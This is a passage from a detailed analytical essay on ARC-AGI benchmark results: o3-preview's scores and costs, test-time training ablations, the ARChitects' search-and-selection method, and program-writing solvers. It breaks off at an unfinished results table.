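All five changed together, so the difference in scores doesn't show how much each contributed. The ARC training could explain the whole gap, because a few hundred practice puzzles teach a model the format and many of the concepts. The compute could also explain most of it, if o1 pro's improvement over o1 is representative. Tuning for conversation may have lowered scores by a few points, and nobody outside OpenAI can say whether the new model was larger or smaller than the old one. The effects might also interact. For instance, six attempts help more when practice has already made the correct grid the most common answer.

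Two further tests would have separated the main possible explanations. One was to run o3-preview without the ARC training, which ARC Prize said in December 2024 it had not yet done. The other was to run the released o3 with six samples and a vote.

The released o3 is better evidence than o3-preview of what reasoning models can do without special preparation. It scored ten times as high as GPT-4o with no direct training on ARC and without a thousand attempts per puzzle. Practice on ARC tasks could therefore explain the last 20 points or so of o3-preview's score, but the first 50 need another explanation, unless indirect exposure accounts for them. At medium effort, o3 also beat o1 by 22 points. Both models came from the same developer and ran at a setting with the same name, but "medium" may not mean the same amount of reasoning in each.

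### Why 82% is not o3's score at high effort

ARC Prize also ran the released o3 at high effort, but the model timed out or returned nothing on 63 of the 100 tasks. Its accuracy on the other 37 was 82%, higher than o3-preview's at the lower-compute setting.

The 37 tasks were unusually easy as a group. ARC Prize found that answers returned sooner were more often correct, and that wrong answers tended to use more tokens. A hard puzzle makes the model reason for longer, and a longer run is more likely to hit a time limit, so the missing tasks were missing partly because they were hard. ARC Prize checked its other results and found that models at lower effort had also done worse on the tasks that o3-high failed to return.

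A model no better than o3 at medium effort could have produced the same figure. Medium effort solved 53 of the 100 tasks. If a run returned answers for 30 of those 53 tasks and only 7 of the other 47, about 81% of its returned answers would be correct.

The results for o4-mini, a smaller model that OpenAI released at the same time, show how misleading such figures can be. It scored 21% at low effort and 42% at medium, both well below o3. At high effort it answered only 29 tasks, so its 89% accuracy on them, though higher than o3's, doesn't show that it was the better model.

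o3-high gave about 30 correct answers on 100 tasks, but other answers are missing, so its true score is uncertain. It could be anywhere from 30%, if the model would have failed every missing task, to 93%, if it would have solved them all. ARC Prize left the run off the leaderboard. It normally counts missing answers as wrong, but that would have put o3-high below o3-low and been no more informative than the range.

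ARC Prize also compared high and medium effort on tasks that both solved. High effort consistently used more tokens to reach the same answer, so on easy puzzles the extra reasoning increased the cost without improving the result.

### How o3-preview found its answers

The scores don't show what o3-preview did with its 335,000 tokens per task. Chollet offered a guess in ARC Prize's report on the test, published on the day of the announcement. He thinks of an ordinary language model as a store of millions of small programs. The model can retrieve and run these programs but cannot combine them into a new program.

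In Chollet's account, o3 supplied the missing step by searching. A chain of thought that describes how to solve a puzzle is a program in natural language, and the model carries out its instructions. o3 would explore many such chains, and a second model, the evaluator, would score how promising each one looked. Chollet compared this to AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which searches a tree of possible moves and spends most of its computation on the good ones. On task 0ca9ddb6, one branch might begin by assuming that every coloured cell gains markings. The evaluator would give this a low score because the light-blue cell in the second demonstration gains none, and the search would back up and try a rule that treats the colours separately.

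Chollet saw two weaknesses in such a system. A natural-language program cannot be run like Python code, so the system depends on the evaluator's assessment, which may be wrong on unfamiliar material. He also believed o3 needed chains of thought labelled by human experts, whereas AlphaZero had learned to play by itself.

Lambert replied in Interconnects that all of this was unnecessary. In his view, o3 is a single language model that OpenAI trained with a great deal of reinforcement learning. It writes one chain of thought from beginning to end, without a second model checking it, and OpenAI gets higher scores by sampling it many times and taking a vote. Because o3 followed o1 by about three months, he thought the simplest explanation was the same method on a larger scale, perhaps with a larger base model. He saw only hearsay in favour of a tree search, but his own account also relies partly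 on hearsay. He reports that OpenAI employees had described o3 as just a model trained with reinforcement learning. They would know, but their remarks are weaker evidence than a technical paper, and OpenAI has not published one that settles the matter.

The token counts slightly support Lambert's view, since a single chain can reach the roughly 55,000 tokens that each sample used on average. But a small search within each sample could produce the same average, if OpenAI counted the tokens in abandoned branches.

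DeepSeek's models are more informative because their developers described how they work. R1 is a single model that reasons in one chain with no search around it, so reinforcement learning can produce the kind of long reasoning Lambert has in mind. R1-Zero also casts doubt on Chollet's second weakness, since it learned to reason without labelled examples. But both models scored around 15%, so their results cannot show that the method is enough to reach 75%. In January 2025, ARC Prize still classed o3-preview as a system with search, but it inferred this from outside and acknowledged that it was speculating about closed systems.

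ARC Prize also measured how many tokens per second OpenAI's reasoning models, including the released o3, produced. The rate varied little between effort levels, except that the small models were faster at low effort. Exploring several branches at once would normally raise the rate, while a steady rate would be expected if higher effort simply means a longer chain of thought. This is only indirect evidence about o3-preview, which is a different model from the released o3, and ARC Prize still considered some advanced form of sampling possible.

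By the end of 2025 the two accounts had moved closer together. ARC Prize's (2025) review of the year described the chain of thought as a refinement loop, in which a model proposes a solution, checks it and revises it. It quotes a passage in which Claude Opus 4.5 writes that its solution breaks one of the puzzle's constraints and that it will look at other arrangements. On one task Google's Gemini 3 Pro used 96 reasoning tokens, while Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version that reasons for longer, used 138,000. Models therefore do explore and reject candidate rules, much as Chollet supposed, and at least some of this happens inside the chain of thought, as Lambert's account suggests. Whether o3-preview also had a separate evaluator remains in dispute, but Lambert's account fits the evidence with fewer assumptions.

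Chollet concluded from o3 that "architecture is everything" and that making the older models bigger could never have worked. If o3 had a search procedure and an evaluator, it was a new kind of system, and his view that language models by themselves cannot adapt to new tasks could still be right. If it was one language model with different training, that view was wrong, and the earlier failures had more to do with how developers trained and used the models than with their architecture.

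### Scores and costs since 2025

In the summer of 2025 the leading commercial models still scored below o3-preview, but they cost far less. The Decoder reported about 68% for xAI's Grok 4 at roughly $1 a task, and 65.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5 at $0.51. At $0.12 a task, GPT-5 Mini scored 54.3%, slightly higher than the released o3 at medium effort. The forum comment *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Pro reached 75% in November at $0.49 a task, almost the same score as o3-preview with six samples. The current estimate for o3-preview is $26 a task, so that score became about 50 times cheaper in eleven months.

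Vahdati and colleagues collected the scores up to February 2026. The highest score since then with a published cost is 98%, which Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro achieved at $0.52 a task. ARC Prize verified the result, which AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz records in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*. In July 2026, ARC Prize reported a score of 97.5% for Anthropic's model in *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

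| Model | Date | Semi-private score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-preview, 6 samples | December 2024 | 75.7% | $26 |
| o3-preview, 1,024 samples | December 2024 | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 65.7% | $0.51 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 75% | $0.49 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 90.5% | $11.64 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | by February 2026 | 84.7% | $0.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | by February 2026 | 93.0% | $1.88 |
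| Gemini 3 Deep Think | by February 2026 | 96.0% | $7.17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | early 2026 | 98% | $0.52 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 97.5% | not reported |

The best models' scores are now too close for the test to rank them. Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% at both high and maximum effort, and it failed only five of the 400 public evaluation tasks at either setting. AnotherWrapper, a site that lists model prices and scores, reports 98.5% for both GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and OpenAI's launch page gives the same figure for Astra. The difference between 97.5% and 98.5% is one puzzle on a set of 100 tasks.

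### What the fall in cost does to the brute-force explanation

The 12 points that o3-preview gained from extra samples came from computation alone. But contrary to the broader claim, a machine does not need enormous amounts of computation during the test to solve these puzzles.

Lower prices alone can't explain the fall in cost. In its expensive setting, o3-preview generated 57 million tokens per task. Gemini 3.1 Pro could generate that many for $0.52 only if its price were below one cent per million tokens. AnotherWrapper lists Gemini 3.8 Flash, from Google's cheaper line of models, at $3.75 per million output tokens. Even at that price, $0.52 buys only about 139,000 tokens, less than half of what o3-preview used with six samples. Unless ARC Prize's cost figures leave out a large part of the work, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more puzzles than either version of o3-preview while generating far fewer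 tokens.

Vahdati and colleagues calculate that the cost of a top score fell 390-fold between o3-preview and GPT-5.2 Pro, and attribute most of this to fewer parallel samples rather than more efficient reasoning. They base this on the difference between o3-preview's two settings, but cutting o3-preview from 1,024 samples to six also lowered its score by 12 points, while reducing the cost by a factor of about 170. GPT-5.2 Pro cost less than half as much as the 6-sample setting and scored 15 points higher. If it did so with few samples, each of its attempts must have been much better than o3-preview's, and needing fewer attempts is one way of reasoning more efficiently.

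The cost of $0.52 per task leaves out training. A company may use a great deal of computation on reinforcement learning so that its model later needs little for each puzzle. Some of that training may have used ARC puzzles or close copies of them, as ARC Prize suspects of the models released since late 2025. A low cost per task could therefore mean either that a model has become better at finding new rules or that it has practised most of the old ones.

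## Experiments with models trained on each puzzle during the test

Outsiders cannot remove components from a commercial model to test their effects, so comparisons between such models leave several explanations possible. The small models that did well in the 2024 ARC contest are better suited to experiments because their developers had the weights and the code. They could run ablations, which involve removing one component, running the system again and counting the tasks it no longer solves.

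Most of these systems relied on test-time training, which updates a model's weights on a task's demonstration pairs before the model attempts the task. This avoids the old objection that a language model with frozen weights cannot adapt to a new rule.

### How the training works

Training on a single puzzle is hard because the puzzle has only about three examples and the answer to the test input is secret. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Abstract Reasoning* (Akyürek, Damani and colleagues, 2024) describes a procedure that deals with both problems.

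Task 0ca9ddb6, the puzzle with the red and blue cells, has three demonstration pairs. The solver holds out one pair, say the second, and keeps the other two as demonstrations, which makes a mock task with a known answer. To solve it, the model must draw the markings around the red and blue cells and leave the light-blue cell alone. Holding out each pair in turn gives three mock tasks, none of which uses the secret answer.

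Augmentation then turns these few mock tasks into many. The solver rotates or reflects all the grids in a mock task, shifts them, doubles their size or joins each one to its mirror image. It also shuffles the colours, so the puzzle might require pink corners around green cells instead of yellow corners around red ones. A model that had memorized "red goes with yellow" would fail on such a copy, so the training rewards reading the colours from the demonstrations.

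Akyürek and colleagues also add two versions of each mock task with the demonstrations in random order, and they list 20 transformations. If the solver applies each transformation once, a task with three pairs yields:

> 3 held-out pairs × 3 versions = 9 mock tasks
>
> 9 mock tasks × (1 original + 20 transformations) = 189 training examples

Some of these are nearly identical, since two demonstrations can be arranged in only two orders. A task with four pairs would yield 252 examples, just over the limit of 250 that the team set to save time.

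Updating every weight of a large model for every puzzle would take a lot of memory. The team instead used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on called an adapter. Most of a model's weights sit in large tables of numbers, or matrices. For each matrix *W* that it adapts, LoRA learns two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, and adds their product to the original (apart from a scaling factor):

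> adapted weights = W + B × A

A matrix with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns holds 16 million numbers. Akyürek and colleagues chose a rank of 128, which for a matrix of this size gives *B* 4,000 rows and 128 columns and *A* 128 rows and 4,000 columns. Together they hold about one million numbers, and training changes only those.

The solver goes through the examples twice, two at a time, so 189 examples give about 190 small updates. Each update makes the correct colours in the held-out output grid slightly more probable. The training also covers the outputs of the demonstrations, except the first, which nobody could predict without having seen an example of the rule.

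After training, the model receives the real task with all three pairs. It gives 12 answers, one for each of two demonstration orders in the original version and five rotated or reflected ones. The solver turns these answers back to the original orientation and votes in two rounds, first picking up to three common answers for each orientation and then submitting the two most common overall. It then discards the adapter and starts the next puzzle from the original weights.

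### What each component contributed

Akyürek and colleagues ran their ablations on 80 public evaluation tasks, 20 from each of four levels of difficulty. They used a version of Meta's Llama with one billion weights, which they had first fine-tuned (trained further) on ARC-like puzzles.

| Version of the system | Tasks solved out of 80 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 29 | 36.3% |
| Adapter training at lower numerical precision | 26 | 32.5% |
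| No training on the demonstration outputs | 26 | 32.5% |
| One adapter shared by all tasks | 22 | 27.5% |
| Training on single pairs, without demonstrations | 18 | 22.5% |
| No transformations | 13 | 16.3% |
| No test-time training | 5 | 6.3% |

The paper describes the main result as a rise in accuracy from 5 to 29. These must be counts of tasks, not percentages, because the paper equates a loss of 16 tasks with a fall of 55%, and 16 is 55% of 29.

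Test-time training multiplied the number of solved tasks by almost six, and the transformations were its most important part. People chose those transformations, so the result can't be credited to the model alone. Their choice built in the knowledge that an ARC puzzle usually remains a sensible puzzle after a rotation or a change of colours. In Chollet's terms that knowledge is a prior, and the system depended on it for more than half of its solutions.

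The row without demonstrations is for a model trained on each input grid and its output without seeing the other pairs, so it had to store the whole rule in its weights. It solved 11 fewer tasks. The adapter therefore seems to help partly by making the model better at inferring a rule from examples in its input, not only by storing the rule.

A single adapter for all the tasks still solved 22, 17 more than the model without test-time training. This adapter had also trained on the demonstration pairs of every task it went on to solve, so the experiment cannot show how much of the gain came from general practice on harder puzzles and how much came from fitting the model to each one.

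A difference of three tasks out of 80 could easily be luck. The team also tuned some settings on the same 80 tasks, which may have inflated the complete version's score. Neither problem casts doubt on the larger differences.

Larger models solved more tasks before test-time training, but the models with one billion and three billion weights did equally well after it. A few minutes of training on the puzzle evidently gave the smaller model much of what the larger one had gained from its size.

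The team's model with eight billion weights scored 47.1% on the full set of 400 public evaluation tasks, up from 18.3%. The paper's text gives the starting score as 39.3%, but its results table lists that number for another team's system, so 18.3% is almost certainly right. The 47.1% score reflects both training and voting, so part of the gain may come from the voting.

A cleaner test of the procedure used a model that Wen-Ding Li and colleagues had fine-tuned for their own system, BARC. Li's team had scored 39.3% with this model and a simpler form of test-time training. With the procedure of Akyürek and colleagues, it scored 53.0%. Because the model's earlier training was the same in both cases, the gain of almost 14 points came from the choice of transformations, adapters and voting method.

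Adding BARC's program writer raised the public score to 61.9%, though Chollet and colleagues' leaderboard lists 62.8%. The difference is less than four tasks and may come from partial credit for tasks with several test inputs. Akyürek and colleagues point out that 61.9% matches the human average of 60.2%, but that average also comes from public tasks. The ensemble scored 47.5% on the semi-private set.

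The team could not enter the main contest because its system needed about 12 hours for 100 tasks on an A100, and Kaggle provided a much slower chip for the same 12 hours.

### MindsAI and the origin of the method

Researchers had used test-time training for image recognition before anyone tried it on ARC. Chollet and colleagues credit Jack Cole and Mohamed Osman, of the MindsAI team, with introducing it to ARC in 2023. The team finished that year with 33% on the private set, the record at the time.

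*Don't Throw the Baby Out with the Bathwater* (Cole and Osman, 2025) describes a system that, like the MIT one, holds out demonstration pairs to create mock tasks and augments them. However, it updates all the model's weights instead of training an adapter, and it uses a different type of model. Most language models process text from left to right, so they cannot use information from an output grid while processing the input grid that precedes it. Cole and Osman chose LongT5, a Google model whose encoder processes the whole puzzle at once. In their tests, it did substantially better than left-to-right models of similar size, although they could not establish that the processing order was the reason.

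AIRV, short for "augment, inference, reverse-augmentation and vote", is a voting method. The model answers several rotated and reflected copies of the puzzle, then the solver undoes the rotation or reflection in each answer and picks the most common grid. Voting helps because correct answers agree across copies more often than mistakes do.

Cole and Osman tested their system's components on the private set, which few ablations of ARC systems have used. Each run had two hours on a single P100 GPU.

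| Model | Direct answer | With voting | With voting and test-time training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-sized, full training | 5% | 13% | 39% |
| Small, about 10% of the training data | 0% | 5% | 12% |
| Large, about 10% of the training data | 10% | 18% | 26% |

They claim a boost of "up to 260%" from voting and a further 300% from test-time training, but these figures are ratios of the new score to the old one. Voting raised the medium-sized model's score from 5% to 13%, and test-time training then tripled it to 39%. The increases are therefore 160% and 200%, or 8 and 26 percentage points. The gains in points are easier to compare with other systems.

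The large model did best of the three with frozen weights, but it fell well behind the medium-sized one when both were trained on each puzzle. Cole and Osman infer that long preparation on ARC-like puzzles makes test-time training more effective, perhaps because the few updates are no longer needed to learn the basics of the format. That is plausible, but the two models also differ in size, and the experiment includes no large model with the full training.

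In the same table, Cole and Osman's large model reached 18% by predicting grids directly with frozen weights, with the help of a vote. ARC Prize itself had measured 14% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the semi-private tasks. Both scores contradict Chollet and colleagues' claim that no such system had passed 11%. The gap between frozen and retrained models was real, but somewhat smaller than they implied.

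Cole and Osman offer two explanations of why the training helps. The first is that it lets the model discard a wrong rule. Suppose the correct answer is the colour of the line that crosses no other line, but the model uses the colour of the thinnest line because that fits the first few examples. Training on held-out pairs penalises the mistake until the model processes the grids differently. The second is that the model already has the right rule but applies it inaccurately. Training on the puzzle may only make it apply the rule more accurately, which matters because a grid with one wrong cell scores zero. The explanations have different implications for fluid abstraction, because only the first would count as finding a new rule during the test. Scores can't be used to distinguish them.

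### The standings of ARC Prize 2024

The 2024 contest opened on 11 June and drew 17,789 entries from 1,430 teams. All entries faced the time and hardware limits described earlier. Nobody won the Grand Prize, but Chollet and colleagues awarded $50,000 to the five best teams that published their code.

| Place | Team | Private score | Prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the ARChitects | 53.5% | $25,000 |
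| 2 | Guillermo Barbadillo | 40% | $10,000 |
| 3 | alijs | 40% | $5,000 |
| 4 | William Wu | 37% | $5,000 |
| 5 | PoohAI | 37% | $5,000 |
| Not ranked | MindsAI | 55.5% | none |

MindsAI had the highest score, two puzzles ahead of the ARChitects, but could not win because it chose not to release its code. Cole and Osman's paper gives their best private score as 58%, presumably from a later run, since the contest record is 55.5%.

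The standings also allow a comparison between test-time training and brute-force search that is hard to make elsewhere, because every entry had the same hardware and the same hidden tasks. The third-placed team, alijs, used brute-force search over hand-written grid operations. Its 40% is the highest score that Chollet and colleagues record for a single brute-force entry. The two leading users of test-time training beat it by about 14 and 16 points. On 100 tasks, that lead is probably real, but it is smaller than the earlier history of the method might suggest. Barbadillo, who also scored 40%, trained a very small language model on each puzzle and combined it with a system that writes programs.

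### How the ARChitects searched for answers

The winning team was Daniel Franzen, Jan Disselhoff and David Hartmann. In *Product of Experts with LLMs* (2025), they describe their method and test it on the public evaluation set.

They started from NeMo-Minitron-8B, an open model with eight billion weights, and cut its vocabulary from more than 120,000 tokens to 64 so that each grid cell became one token. An ordinary vocabulary can merge neighbouring digits into one token, which obscures the grid's layout. After initial training on ARC-like puzzles, the system trained a LoRA adapter for each task, with 64 updates that took 51 seconds on an RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card.

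The entry differed from others in how it produced and chose its answers. A language model writes a grid one cell at a time and assigns a probability to each possible colour. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen colours gives the probability of the whole grid. The simplest approach takes the most probable colour at every step, but this yields only one answer and ignores alternatives that are almost as probable. Random sampling finds some of these alternatives but generates the same grid many times.

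The ARChitects used a depth-first search to find every complete grid with a probability above a threshold, usually 9%. The program fills in a grid cell by cell and keeps track of the accumulated probability. When that falls below the threshold, the program abandons the branch, returns to the last cell with an untried colour and continues from there.

Suppose the answer has 81 cells. In each of 79 cells, the model gives one colour a probability of 99.9%. In each of the other two, it gives one colour 60% and another 40%. Four grids are then likely, with probabilities of about 33%, 22%, 22% and 15%, and the search returns only these four. It can't return more than 11 grids for one version of a puzzle, because the probabilities of all possible grids add up to 100%.

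The program repeats this for 16 versions of the task, made from the eight rotations and reflections of a square, each used twice with different colours and a different order of demonstrations. It then turns the grids back and merges duplicates, which leaves about nine candidate answers per task, although the rules allow only two.

### Why the product can overrule the average

To choose among the candidates, Franzen and colleagues used the same model as a judge. They transformed each candidate along with the puzzle and had the model calculate how probable that grid would be as the answer to each version. Then they multiplied the results. An invented example with two candidates and three versions shows how this differs from taking an average:

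| Version of the puzzle | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 25% |
| Mirrored | 70% | 25% |
| Rotated | 1% | 50% |
| Average | 47% | 33% |
| Product | 0.5% | 3.1% |

The average favours A, which looks good in two versions out of three. The product favours B by a factor of six, because a single very low probability drags the whole product down. (With only two candidates the solver could submit both, but with nine the order matters.)

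There is good reason to distrust candidate A. Rotating a puzzle together with its answer doesn't change whether the answer is correct, so a correct grid should score well in every orientation. A wrong grid may score well only because of the order in which the model writes the cells. Starting from the top left, the model may have to choose a colour before working out the part of the grid that determines it, and later cells build on the mistake. In a rotated copy the model starts from another corner, where the same mistake may be obvious. The product has the opposite weakness, since one mistakenly low score can cause a correct answer to be rejected.

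Franzen and colleagues support the method with a theorem about Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another. They combine the versions by the geometric mean, which ranks candidates in the same order as the product, and show that:

> divergence of the combination from the truth = average divergence of the single versions + log Z, where log Z ≤ 0

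Here Z is the sum of the geometric means over all possible grids. It falls below 1 when the versions disagree, and the combination is then closer to the truth than the single versions are on average. This justifies combining the versions, but not choosing the product over an ordinary average, which also does at least as well as the single versions do on average. The evidence for preferring the product is experimental. With the same candidates from the depth-first search, multiplying solved 71.6% of the public evaluation tasks, while averaging solved 66.6%.

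The selection method worked best on Sudoku. The team fine-tuned a smaller model on 128,000 Sudoku puzzles and used no test-time training, since the rules never change. The system solved 53% of 1,000 new puzzles, and whenever the correct grid was among the candidates, choosing by the product always gave the right answer. An error in a Sudoku grid breaks a fixed rule, so it is easier to detect than an error in an ARC grid, where the rule is uncertain.

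### The order of the steps

The ARChitects measured the effect of their components by adding them one at a time and testing each version on the public evaluation set. They did this for their main model and for a Llama model with three billion parameters.

| System | Llama-3.2-3B | NeMo-Minitron-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Initial training only, two random samples | 14.9% | 18.3% |
| Adding test-time training | 40.9% | 44.5% |
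| Adding answers to 16 versions of the puzzle | 52.9% | 62.5% |
| Adding selection by product | 59.5% | 67.6% |
| Adding depth-first search | 61.4% | 71.6% |

It is tempting to read this as a list of what each component is worth, with 26 points for test-time training and 4 for the search. But each gain depends on what the system already contained. Another experiment in the same paper makes this visible for the last two steps:

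| Source of candidates | Select by highest single probability | Select by product |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable colour at each step | 63.3% | 67.6% |
| Depth-first search | 63.5% | 71.6% |

The search adds 0.2 points if it is introduced before the product and 4.0 points if it is introduced after. Likewise, the product adds 4.3 points without the search and 8.1 points with it. Extra candidates help only if the system can tell good ones from bad, and careful selection helps little when there are few candidates. Together, the two add about 8 points, and there is no single correct way to divide that gain between them.

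Lowering the search threshold to 0.5% shows the same dependence. The share of tasks whose candidates included the correct grid rose from 76.0% to 83.5%, but the final score rose only from 71.6% to 71.8% because the model could not reliably pick the correct grid from the candidates.

The 26-point gain from test-time training is better supported. The ARChitects added test-time training before any form of voting. Cole and Osman added it after voting, to a different model on different tasks, and also gained 26 points. The exact match is a coincidence, but both gains were large, so the order of the steps did not create them. Answering several versions of a puzzle and voting on the results added 8 points for Cole and Osman, who did it before test-time training, but 18 for the ARChitects, who did it afterwards. Voting probably helps more once training on the puzzle has made the correct answer common.

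The complete run on 400 tasks took 20 hours and 50 minutes on one RTX 4090. At the rental price of 36 cents an hour that Franzen and colleagues assume, it cost $7.50, or just under 2 cents a task. The depth-first search helped keep the time and cost down. Beam search, a common alternative that extends several partial answers side by side, reached the same 71.6% but took more than three times as long overall.

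o3-preview scored 82.8% on the same public tasks with six samples, at $17 a task by the original estimate, which Franzen and colleagues cite. The ARChitects came within about 11 points of it for roughly a thousandth of the cost. The comparison is a little generous to them. It sets the price of renting a chip against the price a company charges its customers, and it leaves out 98 hours of initial training on a much faster chip. Their model was also a specialist that could do nothing except grid puzzles. On the private tasks of the contest, their winning entry scored 53.5%, far below the public result.

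### Training on a puzzle and nothing else

All of these systems started from a language model trained on a large amount of text and then on ARC-like puzzles. Their ablations show what test-time training adds to such a model, but not how much it could do without that earlier training. Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck (2026), in *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC*, tested this with two much smaller networks. VARC has 18 million weights and treats a grid as an image. TRM has 7 million and improves a draft answer by passing it through the same network many times.

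In one condition, the networks started each public evaluation task with random weights and trained only on augmented copies of that task's roughly two to five demonstration pairs. In the other conditions, they first trained on the 400 public training tasks.

| Network | Best score without earlier training | Best score with earlier training |
|---|---|---|
| VARC | 35.5% | 40.0% |
| TRM | 19.6% | 37.5% |

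VARC scored 35.5% starting from random weights, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, despite its extensive prior training, scored 21% on these tasks when it answered directly. Leaked solutions cannot explain VARC's score, because random weights contain no memorized solutions, although its designers may have tuned its structure to the public tasks. Earlier training almost doubled TRM's score, so starting from random weights does not work as well for every network.

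Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck also varied the amount of training on each puzzle. They define it as the number of examples that the network processes, counting repetitions:

> presentations = demonstration pairs × variants of the task × repetitions

Multiplying three pairs by 51 variants and 100 repetitions gives 15,300. With 1,001 variants, the total is 300,300. They tested both totals with both numbers of variants, adjusting the repetitions to fit. The larger total raised the score in every comparison, typically by 5 or 6 points. For VARC, it also increased the time needed for 400 tasks on an A100 from between 12 and 18 hours to more than 190 hours, or about half an hour per puzzle.

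Adding variants helped less reliably. At a fixed number of presentations, going from 51 to 1,001 variants helped TRM in nine comparisons out of ten and VARC in only three. This suggests that some networks get most of the benefit from the first few dozen variants. It is consistent with the MIT team's finding that transformations are essential, since even the smaller setting has 51 variants. Each result comes from a single run, so differences of a point or two mean little.

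By Chollet's definition of intelligence, VARC without earlier training has very little experience. Processing three pairs 300,000 times takes a great deal of computation, but his formula ignores computation, and the copies contain no information about the puzzle beyond the pairs and the transformations that produced them. The network does have priors from Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck, who gave it a design suited to images and used the augmented copies to build in the assumption that rotations and changes of colour leave a puzzle solvable. With these two priors and a handful of examples, a network about 400 times smaller than the ARChitects' model solved more than a third of the public evaluation tasks.

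## Systems that write and check programs

Most of the systems in the last section predicted the answer grid directly. Other competitors in 2024 used induction, writing candidate programs that they could run on the demonstration pairs before answering. Suppose that for task 0ca9ddb6, the puzzle with the red and blue cells, a program marks the red cells correctly but paints orange sides around cells of all other colours, not only blue. It reproduces the first demonstration output because that grid has only a red cell and a blue cell. In the second pair, it wrongly paints three orange cells around the light-blue cell in the top row. It gets 78 of the 81 cells right, but the solver rejects it because the output doesn't match exactly. This check needs no human judge or second model. A chain of thought in ordinary language cannot be tested this way, which Chollet saw as one of o3's weaknesses.

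A program can fit every demonstration and still be wrong. For example, one that simply stored the demonstration outputs would be useless on a new input. Li, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, trained a language model to write ARC programs and found that about 9% of those that fitted all the demonstrations gave the wrong test output. In about half of the affected tasks, most of the fitting programs were still right, so a majority vote would have corrected the mistake. Two or three demonstrations are evidently enough to expose most wrong rules, at least when the model has learned to write sensible programs.

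### Where the candidate programs come from

Checking a program takes little computation, but finding the right one is hard. The leading solvers of 2020 relied on brute-force search through combinations of hand-written grid operations, such as rotating the grid or cropping it to one object. With 100 operations, there are a million three-step sequences, and each further step multiplies that number by 100. The search therefore finds only rules that a short program built from these operations can express.

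A language model can use a task's demonstrations to write candidate programs in a general-purpose language. Ryan Greenblatt's system of June 2024 had GPT-4o write thousands of Python programs for each task. The prompt contained one detailed example of a correct solution and showed each grid in several forms, including an image and text. The system ran the programs on the demonstrations and had GPT-4o revise those that came close. Jeremy Berman adopted parts of this design for his own entry and describes them in *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5*.

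ARC Prize (2024) lists the result as 42% on the public evaluation set and 43% on the semi-private set, although Greenblatt put 50% in the title of his write-up. GPT-4o could evidently write a correct program for many puzzles it could not solve directly, but only once in many attempts, and the check picked out that attempt.

Generating more programs raised scores steadily, but each gain of a few percentage points required doubling the number of programs. Chollet and colleagues estimate that this method could reach 85% with 100 million programs per task, which implies a gain of about 3 points per doubling. Li and colleagues' program writer gained about 4 points per doubling, solving 14% of the public evaluation tasks with fewer than 400 programs per task and 38% with 20,000.

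The need for so many attempts helps explain why different methods led ARC Prize's two 2024 rankings. Li and colleagues could run only the small version on Kaggle's hardware, and its program writer solved 4% of the private tasks. Their grid predictor solved 18% under the same limits, even without test-time training. A system that only wrote programs came first on the public leaderboard, which allowed about 1,000 times as much compute.

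### Berman's evolutionary search

That system, Berman's, used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write a first generation of Python functions. It ranked them by how many demonstration pairs they reproduced completely, and broke ties by counting correct cells in the remaining pairs. The best functions became parents, which the system gave back to the model with a request for improved versions. This repeated until a function fitted every demonstration or the model had written 500 functions for the task. The faulty program for 0ca9ddb6 would make a good parent, since it solves one pair and misses only three cells in another.

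Keeping only the best functions can also leave the search stuck. In Berman's example, 30 functions solve the first two of a task's three demonstrations, and a single other function solves the third. A system that keeps the top ten discards that function. He therefore ran a second track alongside the ordinary one, in which a prompt combined several parents and included, for each demonstration, at least one that solved it, if any function did.

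Berman's system scored 58.5% on the public evaluation set and 53.6% on the semi-private set. Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone scored 14%, but ARC Prize had measured that by mid-2024, and Berman used the latest version available to him. A newer version of the model may explain part of the gain of nearly 40 points, but probably not most of it.

It is less clear how much the evolution contributed. Berman tested it on 60 training tasks, with 200 model calls per task in each condition. Writing all 200 functions in one generation solved 42 tasks, while four generations of 50 solved 45. He took this as confirmation that several generations work better, but a difference of three tasks could easily be chance.

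By his breakdown, 19 of the 45 solutions came from the later generations, so the first 50 functions had solved 26 tasks. If the first 50 functions did equally well in the other condition, 150 fresh attempts added 16 solutions, compared with 19 from 150 revisions. Most of the benefit in this test came from having more programs to check, and revision made the extra attempts only slightly more productive.

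Berman doubts that the method extends far beyond ARC. An ARC program can be tested on the demonstrations, but most open-ended problems have no such test. He also reports that the model's written reasoning was full of plainly false statements. His system could still work because it checked the program's output, not the explanation.

### One model trained in two ways

Greenblatt and Berman used different models from the teams that predicted grids, so their scores do not show whether writing programs or predicting grids directly works better on ARC. Li and colleagues made a fairer comparison by fine-tuning two copies of the same model, the eight-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1, on the same synthetic puzzles. They trained one copy to write the Python program behind each puzzle and the other to predict the output grid.

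The puzzles also came from programs. The team wrote 100 of these programs by hand, each with a description of the rule, a function that applies it and another that generates suitable input grids. Language models then recombined them to make many thousands of new puzzles. Both copies therefore had the same prior knowledge and practice, and differed only in what they learned to produce.

In the first experiments, the program writer solved 18.8% of the public evaluation tasks and the grid predictor 15.3%. Together they solved 26.5%, and most of the tasks that one solved, the other did not. To check whether this was due to chance, Li and colleagues repeated the training with different random starting points. Models that used the same method still solved much the same tasks as each other, so the difference came from the method.

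The team then scaled up the system with 400,000 synthetic puzzles, more samples and test-time training for the grid predictor. If any program fitted the demonstrations, the combined system used it. Otherwise, it used the predicted grid.

| Version of the full system | Public evaluation set |
|---|---|
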